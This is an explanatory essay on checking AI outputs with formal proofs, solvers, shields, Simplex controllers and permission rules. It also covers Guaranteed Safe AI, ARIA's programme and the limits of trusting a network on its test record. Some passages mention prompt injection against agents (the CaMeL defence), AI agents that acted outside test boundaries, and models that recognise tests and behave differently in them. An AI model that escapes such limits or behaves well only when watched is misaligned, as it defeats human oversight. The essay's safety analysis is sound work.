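By 2026, models were writing research-level proofs. In August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The document is 249 pages long, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader who trusts the formal proofs needs to examine only twelve formal statements and the axioms. The reader can also run a second, independent checker.

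Such a reader would learn that the theorems are true, but not whether they are new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. The specification didn't cover novelty or credit, so the checker didn't test for them.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, but outside counts differ. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives about 42 percent of the main results, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* about a third of the results, and Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent. The highest and lowest figures may describe the same set of proofs, since 42 percent of the main results would be about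 156, close to 162, if each family has one main result.

By any of these counts, most of the release had no formal proof. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs. Lean's kernel catches sign errors like this one, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the step before it.

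Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

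Mathematicians have to check the unverified results themselves, as they did in February, when OpenAI published its attempts at a set of research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) conceded that the correctness of those attempts was "hard to establish without expert review". Experts can read ten such proofs, but they will struggle to read several hundred.

Formalising everything would avoid this problem, and the process is rapidly getting faster. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in some 13 million lines of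 code. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing so.

### When more attempts help

A sound checker makes even a very unreliable model useful. Suppose that a model produces a valid formal proof in 5 percent of its attempts at a problem. Anyone who trusted a single attempt would be wrong 19 times out of 20. But a developer can run 100 attempts and keep only a proof that Lean accepts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

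1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The 95 or so failed attempts use computing time, but none reaches a user as a wrong answer.

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A 5 percent success rate across many problems could also mean that the model always solves one problem in 20 and never solves the others. In that case, 100 attempts per problem would solve no more problems than one attempt. Real models probably lie between these extremes, since some problems can be solved by a lucky attempt and others need an idea that the model doesn't have.

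OpenAI's October release gives a rough idea of how often a model fails to produce a result. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems, and 372 families of results would be about 9 percent of that. The true success rate may differ, because a family can combine several problems and many published results lack a formal proof. Willison (2026) noted that, for the ten results in August, OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

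### When the statement is wrong

More attempts can't correct a mistake in the statement itself. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If a translator leaves out the word "positive", the formal version is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would accept a correct proof that it is false. A translator can also make a statement too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both above 3 and below 2, any conclusion follows from them, and the model can prove the "theorem" in one line.

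Suppose that 2 percent of problem statements have such a fault, and that a wrong statement is as hard to prove as a right one. With a 5 percent chance of success per attempt, 1,000 problems would give:

| Attempts per problem | Problems with a checked proof | Of these, proofs of the wrong statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 10 | 401 | 8 |
| 50 | 923 | 18 |
| 100 | 994 | 20 |

The share of wrong statements stays at 2 percent however many attempts the developer pays for, while their number grows from 1 to 20.

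The share can be far higher if the faulty statements are easier to prove. Suppose the model can solve only 5 percent of the 980 correctly stated problems, however often it tries, but can prove all 20 faulty ones because they are trivial. It then returns 69 checked proofs, 20 of which (29 percent) are proofs of faulty statements. People who use models on very hard problems should therefore be most suspicious of the statements the model manages to prove.

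Translations into formal language are sometimes wrong. The *minif2f* package in Reservoir, Lean's package index, offers a version of a well-known set of competition problems "with corrections to formalizations". In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the work as full of errors. Experts were satisfied with later work by Anthropic and Axiom, so the error rate seems to have fallen sharply within a few months.

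A developer can reduce the risk by having two translators work separately and checking whether their versions are logically equivalent. If each is wrong 2 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.04 percent of cases. But an ambiguous sentence can easily mislead both in the same way, especially if both are language models trained on similar text.

### A checked theorem with an unchecked proof

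Even when the formal statement is right, the check may not cover the text that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, together with a false proof. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors without noting the change, and Lean accepted that version. A user who saw only that the proof had passed might conclude that her own argument was right.

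Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's size using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean theorem uses five, a stronger assumption that makes the result weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different arguments. They conclude that the Lean code can't settle whether the paper's proof is correct, and they take no position on that themselves.

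The theorem itself probably holds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters more to a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma, because no machine has checked that version.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no computer can solve it for every program. Like the hardness theorems about explaining networks, this result is limited to methods that must handle every case, here every possible ambiguity in mathematical text. People can still compare one theorem with its translation. But the result suggests that nobody will build a translator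 that is sound in the way the kernel is.

### Language models that call a solver

In proof checking, the language model searches for the answer and a program verifies it. A solver can also do the search, so the model only has to write the question in logic. The solver then finds values that satisfy all the conditions or proves that none exist.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give one talk, Ana speaks before Ben, and Carla doesn't speak last. An organiser asks whether Carla must speak first. The model writes Ana < Ben and Carla ≠ 3, and the solver finds two possible orders, Ana–Carla–Ben and Carla–Ana–Ben, so the answer is no. If the model misreads "before" as "immediately before", it writes Ben = Ana + 1. Only Carla–Ana–Ben remains, and the solver correctly proves from the wrong conditions that Carla must speak first.

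In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of using a solver on five sets of logic problems. The solver improved accuracy by an average of 39.2 percent over prompting the model for a direct answer, and by 18.4 percent over asking it to reason in writing first. On the hardest set, puzzles from the American law-school admission test, even GPT-4 wrote formulas that the solver could run for fewer than half of the puzzles, a much lower share than on the other sets. Newer models reason better on their own and also write better formulas, so the benefit today could be quite different.

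Solvers are also limited by the difficulty of the problem. A solver may run out of time on a scheduling question with thousands of conditions, and a careful system then has to report "unknown" instead of letting the model guess. Many questions can't go to a solver at all because nobody can write exact conditions for a good answer, as with a request for a condolence letter.

### Forcing the output into a format

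Programs that use a model's output often need it in a fixed format, such as a form with a name, a date and an amount. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by changing the last step of text generation. Before the decoder picks each token, a separate program works out which tokens the format allows, and the decoder sets the probability of all others to zero.

Suppose the format allows the customer-support model described earlier to output only "escalate_case" (20.2 percent) or "ask_clarify" (14.2 percent). The decoder divides each of these probabilities by their total, 34.4 percent, and gets 58.7 and 41.3 percent. The output is now certain to be an allowed command, unless a length limit cuts it off. It may still be the wrong command for this customer. The model had put most of its probability on "lookup_order", which the format forbids.

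Constrained decoding, which removes invalid tokens one step at a time, can also distort the answer. Suppose a model starts with token A 90 percent of the time and token B 10 percent of the time. After A, it continues in the required format only 1 percent of the time, but after B it always does. If a developer let the model write freely and discarded every badly formatted output, about 92 percent of the rest would start with B. With constrained decoding, 90 percent start with A, because A has a valid continuation, and the model is then forced to write that continuation even though it would almost never have chosen it. Generating and discarding avoids the distortion, but in this example it would take about nine attempts per usable answer.

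Researchers disagree about whether restricting a model's output format harms its reasoning. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that format restrictions lowered performance on reasoning tasks, and that stricter formats generally did more harm, although some classification tasks improved. This was partly because, on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that constrained decoding improved accuracy on its tasks by up to 4 percent and could make generation faster. But the best of the tools it compared supported about twice as many real-world formats as the worst.

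These results are compatible if much of the harm comes from how people design the format. A developer can let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final answer, which keeps most of the benefit but leaves the reasoning unchecked.

### Checking ordinary text against rules

Companies would like a similar guarantee for answers in plain language, such as a chatbot's advice about parental leave. Amazon sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first turns a company's policy document into variables and logical rules, which staff can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or leaves something undetermined.

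Suppose the policy grants leave only to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service:

eligible ⇔ full-time and months > 12

An employee writes that she works full time and has been with the company "for a year", and the chatbot tells her that she is eligible. If the translator records months = 12, the solver finds a contradiction and the system can block the answer. If the translator interprets "a year" as "at least a year" and records 13 months, the same answer passes. The solver works correctly in both cases. The outcome depends on how the translator, a learned model, interprets "a year", and nobody can fully explain how it arrives at that interpretation.

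When Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, reports soundness above 99 percent. Both figures come from Amazon itself. The paper's method translates each answer several times and checks whether the translations are logically equivalent. Each extra translation requires another call to a language model, so each answer costs more and takes longer.

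A checker that is 99 percent sound isn't sound in the sense that proof checkers are. How much it protects users depends on what the 99 percent measures. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. If the checker passes 1 percent of the wrong answers, 5 reach customers. If it instead judges 99 percent of all answers correctly, it makes 100 mistakes, which could all be wrong answers that it passes. Neither figure measures how many correct answers the checker blocks or can't settle. If it blocked or couldn't settle a fifth of the 9,500 correct answers, the company would have to withhold 1,900 good answers or send them to a human.

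The error rate on ordinary questions may also be a poor guide to the error rate on hostile ones. A customer who wants a refund she isn't entitled to can keep rephrasing her request until a translation comes out in her favour. If each rephrasing had an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the checker, she would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. With a sound checker and a correct specification, no number of tries would get a wrong answer through.

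## Limiting actions with shields, fallback controllers and permission rules

A developer can hold back an answer until a checker accepts it, but actions are harder to check. A learned system that steers a car, opens a valve or sends emails may take a step that looks harmless but makes an accident unavoidable seconds later. A program that restricts actions therefore needs a model of what could happen next.

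### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, place a program called a shield between a learning agent and its environment. Engineers first write down a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, which lists everything that could happen after each action. An algorithm then works out which actions to allow. It starts with the set *S*₀ of all states that obey the rule, and repeatedly removes every state from which no action is certain to stay in the set:

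*S*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *S*ₖ with at least one action whose possible results all lie in *S*ₖ

When no more states need to be removed, the remaining states form the set *W*. In each of them, the shield lets the agent choose any action whose possible results all lie in *W*.

For example, a robot might be in a corridor of five cells, with a wall beside cell 1 and a drop beyond cell 5. On each turn it can move left, stay or move right. Cells 1 to 3 are dry, and moves from there always work. Cells 4 and 5 are wet. On each turn that starts there, the robot has a 10 percent chance of sliding one cell towards the drop, whatever it tries to do. The rule is that it must never fall.

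| Cell | After "left" | After "stay" | After "right" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dry) | 1 | 1 | 2 | Kept, all actions allowed |
| 2 (dry) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Kept, all actions allowed |
| 3 (dry) | 2 | 3 | 4 | Kept, "right" forbidden |
| 4 (wet) | 3 or 5 | 4 or 5 | 5 | Removed in round 2 |
| 5 (wet) | 4 or drop | 5 or drop | drop | Removed in round 1 |

The algorithm removes cell 5 first, because every action there could end in a fall. No step from cell 4 leads to the drop, but the robot may slide into cell 5, so the next round removes cell 4. The robot can still stay in cell 3 or step back from it, so the process stops with *W* = {1, 2, 3}.

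The robot pays for this certainty. Say that it can fetch one parcel, worth 10 points in cell 4 or 2 points in cell 1. The shield keeps it out of cell 4, so it gets 2 points. Without the shield, it could step into cell 4, take the better parcel and head straight back. If *p*₄ and *p*₅ are its chances of eventually falling from the two wet cells, then

*p*₄ = 0.1 *p*₅

*p*₅ = 0.1 + 0.9 *p*₄

and *p*₄ comes to about 1.1 percent. If a fall costs 100 points, the trip is worth about 8.9 points on average, so the shield costs the robot 6.9 points. The parcel in cell 1 becomes the better choice only if a fall costs more than about 728 points. The shield takes no account of these sums and would forbid the same step if the chance of sliding were one in a million.

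Other shields do use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the lowest achievable chance of disaster, and compares shields with different risk thresholds. One test environment is a slippery cliff above lava. In the corridor, a limit of 2 percent per trip would let the robot fetch the better parcel. But small risks accumulate, and a robot that set out to make 100 such trips would have about a 67 percent chance of falling.

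The software generates its model with a single command because the test environment is itself a program, but engineers have to write the model for a water tank themselves. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, the tank must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Three seconds at full flow add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. Within these limits, the agent learns by trial and error which water levels use the least energy.

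In all of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, and it learned faster than an unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation. The car lost points for crashing, which probably explains why the shield didn't lower its score. The corridor robot does worse with a shield because its best parcel lies in a forbidden cell.

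Developers can build a shield without understanding the agent's network, and the shield can correct the actions of an agent that has already finished training. The shield has to stay in place because training may not remove the agent's tendency to choose unsafe actions.

But the guarantee depends on the model. If cell 3 turns out to be wet too, the robot can obey the shield, slide into cell 4 and eventually fall. A more cautious model would cover that case, but if it treats every cell as possibly wet, the algorithm removes all five and no shield is possible. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method, but consider it unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

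### A simple controller that takes over

Control engineers use a related design called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee that normally runs the system, and a monitor that determines when to switch to a simple, safe one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

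The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and the backup simply brakes. The car's speed is *v*, it can accelerate by at most *a* and brake at *b*, and the monitor checks every τ seconds. The monitor must switch if

*d* < *v*τ + ½*a*τ² + (*v* + *a*τ)² / 2*b*

The right-hand side adds the distance the car could cover before the next check to the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 42.8 metres. The monitor works without an explanation of why the learned controller is speeding up. But if rain reduces the braking to *b* = 3, the car needs 70 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road will switch too late.

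Engineers can set a cautious limit to allow for rain, but the backup will take over in many situations that the learned controller would have handled well. Performance suffers most in the traditional design, where the backup stays in control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs. They tested this on a rover in a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

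The traditional design also requires proving in advance that the backup is safe, which is hard if the backup is complicated. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replaced this proof with checks during operation. In one version, the system stores the most recent path that passed the check and follows it if a new proposal fails. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Both controllers can therefore be opaque, as long as the program checking the paths has an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

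A monitor also needs the obstacle's location. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, an agent played a submarine video game from the screen image, while its shield got the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A real car must estimate distances from its sensors, often with another neural network. A second detector helps little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours combining different algorithms or types of sensor, so that they share fewer weaknesses.

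Simplex remains current mainly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends enforcement during operation as a practical complement to testing and proof.

### Permission rules for agents that read text

An agent built on a language model rarely has a safe fallback action comparable to braking. It can refuse to send an email, but it usually can't recall one it has already sent. It also reads text from strangers, which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Permission rules limit the damage those instructions can do by controlling which data can influence which actions.

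In CaMeL, a system Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan for it in a restricted form of Python. Another model extracts information from documents but has no access to tools such as email. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line. Text in a document can change a value that the plan uses, but it can't add a step.

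The interpreter also attaches labels to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. If it computes *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

So *z* has all the sources of *x* and *y*, and only people who may read both *x* and *y* may read *z*. Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarise a budget and some interview notes and send the summary to Carla. Ana, Ben and Carla may read the budget, but only Ana and Ben may read the notes. Only Ana and Ben may read the summary, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks Ana to approve it. The interpreter checks only the labels, so the wording of the summary doesn't affect the result.

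This also explains why some legitimate tasks fail. The summary might contain nothing confidential, but the interpreter doesn't check its content. Tasks also fail when their steps depend on something the agent hasn't read yet. If Ana writes "do everything on the list in my inbox", the planning model has to write the steps without seeing the list. An operator can let some of these tasks go ahead by asking users for approval, but people who get many requests may stop reading them carefully.

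*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts the system resources a program can use. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a proper message from one that leaks data, whereas CaMeL checks each use of a tool against the origin of the data. But CaMeL uses Python, which has features that make programs hard to analyse before they run, and this prevents strong guarantees about where information flows. The paper recommends replacing Python with a purpose-built language that has only bounded loops and simple conditions. Even a perfect interpreter wouldn't check whether the information is true, so if the notes give the wrong date for a meeting, the summary may repeat it.

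Permission rules also cover only the actions that go through the program that enforces them. Even if that program works correctly, it can't stop an agent from reaching the internet through a connection that its operators forgot to close. In 2026, AI agents acted outside the boundaries set for tests, some of which were misconfigured.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending such guarantees to AI systems far more powerful than a valve controller. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The corridor has a small version of each: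 the map of wet and dry cells, the rule against falling, and the algorithm that removes cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect tests and behave well only during them. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

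The proposal allows the network to stay opaque. A verifier can check the system's outputs one at a time, so there is no need to verify a large network, which existing tools can't do. People would need to understand the world model instead of the network. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may often be easier, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, but they acknowledge that this may vary between domains.

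"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide. A weak world model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret, and a very strong one comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. One system can combine a strict model of its own sensors with a looser model of the people around it.

Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Engineers routinely write specifications for collision avoidance, but "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and under what circumstances. An easily measured substitute may work well in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

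### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its software wouldn't cause a failure. But one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions to software. The proof didn't cover other risks, such as a defective transistor or the landing itself.

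Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could verify whether the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a conservative limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

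A commenter under Dickson's essay called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The paper contains both proposals, so either reading is fair. A machine can compare a sequence with a list of known pathogens without simulating a human body, but it may miss a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

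Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection that the world may be too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, then in the real world it does so with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this gives 90 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over 10,000. It therefore helps to approve a system for a limited period and verify it again before it continues, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. But someone still has to estimate ε, and a model is most likely to be wrong in situations nobody has seen before.

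They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside an opaque network, where people might not be able to read or verify it. Verifying safety is also harder than causing harm, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan the system is allowed to carry out.

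Their most convincing reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge the assumption that a road is dry, which would be hard to do if it were implicit in the training data. This is a good reason to build world models, but stating a doubtful assumption explicitly doesn't make the guarantee that depends on it reliable.

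People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list each person's possible behaviours without predicting which will occur, and the verifier could check the system against all of them. This keeps the model readable, but it can cause the same problem as a corridor in which every cell might be wet. If a pedestrian might jump in front of the car at any moment, there is no provably safe way to drive past her, so engineers have to assume that some behaviours won't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup that can take over, much as in Simplex.

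Some researchers hope to learn suitable models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they interact with their environment while also building a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. It cites existing methods for measuring how far some learned models depart from the environment, but the combined approach is still only a proposal. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions aren't enough to make such a model safe. Errors in a system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans can also lead to unsafe decisions, and later updates may preserve those errors.

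### How ARIA's programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024, initially under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

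The programme has since moved away from that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this research to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on AI in physical systems.

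Nora Ammann later took over as director. In May 2026, she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By December, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents.

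Cybersecurity suits formal proof much better than biology does. Engineers can specify a program's behaviour exactly, so Dickson's objection is weaker here, and he too considers code verification worthwhile. Ammann notes that verified components from HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. These components included the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. The effort needed for such proofs has so far grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann is betting that AI will reduce it.

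One of Dickson's practical objections applies even here. A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in use matches the one in the proof, and Ammann lists this among the problems that still need work. The programme is due to end in 2027. Ammann still includes a main controller with a monitor and a backup among the programme's possible applications, but the projects ARIA chose for its cybersecurity round mostly aim at the narrower goal of securing software and hardware.

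## Whether a reliable check can stand in for an explanation

Most uses of large networks have no exact specification for a program to check. Nobody can define in symbols what pneumonia looks like on a chest X-ray, so a hospital can't use a proof checker to verify a network's readings of the scans. But it can compare the network's answers with what doctors later find, and it may decide to rely on a network that is nearly always right. Whether a record of accuracy can replace an explanation depends on who wants the explanation and why.

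A doctor who has to choose a treatment this afternoon mainly wants to know how likely the network's answer is to be right, and she can learn that from a good record. An engineer whose network keeps missing pneumonia in children can see from the record that there is a fault, but not what to change. A manager about to buy new X-ray machines wants to know whether the network will still work on their images, which aren't in the record yet. And a patient whom the hospital sends home may want a reason she can dispute, which an accuracy figure doesn't give her because it is the same for every patient.

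### The case for relying on a track record

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this kind of reliance for computer simulations. They accept that no human can follow every relevant step of a large simulation, which makes it essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. They argue that a scientist is still justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism.

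Durán and Formanek's account adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't. Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to know how the machine works, or even that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods that show a simulation to be reliable.

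Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons. They consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is supposed to compute, and validation compares the program's results with the world. Another source is robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, one that represented individual Italians and one that linked whole populations through travel. The other two sources are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, though they regard expert knowledge as weak by itself.

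They think much of this could extend to other uses of computers, but some of the support is missing for a trained network. Engineers can verify the code that multiplies the weights, but they can't verify the weights in the same way, because nobody has a mathematical model of pneumonia to check them against. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence, since ten networks trained on the same scans may all have learned the same mistake. The remaining support is mostly validation and history, which for a network both consist of tests.

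Medicine has long relied on tests in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations, however, have sometimes done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved the theory false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more people were getting cancer and dying in the treated group than in the control group.

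On this argument, a careful trial is better evidence than an explanation when causes are poorly understood. A hospital that chooses a less accurate network because people can understand how it works may miss illnesses that a more accurate one would have found. Regulators could instead approve a network for one task, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, after testing it on data from several places and comparing it with the care patients already get.

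However, a more accurate model can help fewer patients if doctors are less willing to act on its findings. Suppose an opaque network finds 95 of every 100 tumours, but doctors distrust it and act on only 80 percent of its findings. Patients then benefit in 76 cases. If a readable model finds 88 tumours and doctors act on 95 percent of its findings, patients benefit in about 84. These figures are invented, and the real ones could favour either model. A trial can still settle which model is better for patients if it measures what happens to them as well as how often the model is right.

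### How much a clean record proves

A record without failures can justify only a limited claim. If a network fails on a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, a statistician sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower. The last column assumes that an expert needs one minute to judge each answer and works 2,000 hours a year:

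| Tests without a failure | Failure rate is below | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 25 years |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the last claim to about 4.7 million. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a chatbot that gives ten million answers a day could meet that limit and still fail almost ten times daily.

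The tests also have to be independent. If a hospital has 3,000 scans from 300 patients, it has something closer to 300 tests. Retraining produces a different network, so strictly speaking the count of tests starts again. Developers can also fool themselves by testing many versions and keeping the one that passes. Suppose 20 versions all fail at exactly the rate that a clean record is meant to rule out. If their tests are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one gets a clean record.

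The bound covers only the conditions that the tests sampled. Suppose a network always misreads scans that show a certain implant, which appears in one of every 100,000 scans at a hospital. A test on 3,000 scans has a 97 percent chance of including none. The hospital can then correctly claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it opens a clinic where one patient in ten has the implant, the failure rate there is at least 10 percent. A hostile user can change the conditions even more by finding one input that fails and sending it every time. And if a model recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, it may behave differently in them than it does with users.

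### Right answers for the wrong reasons

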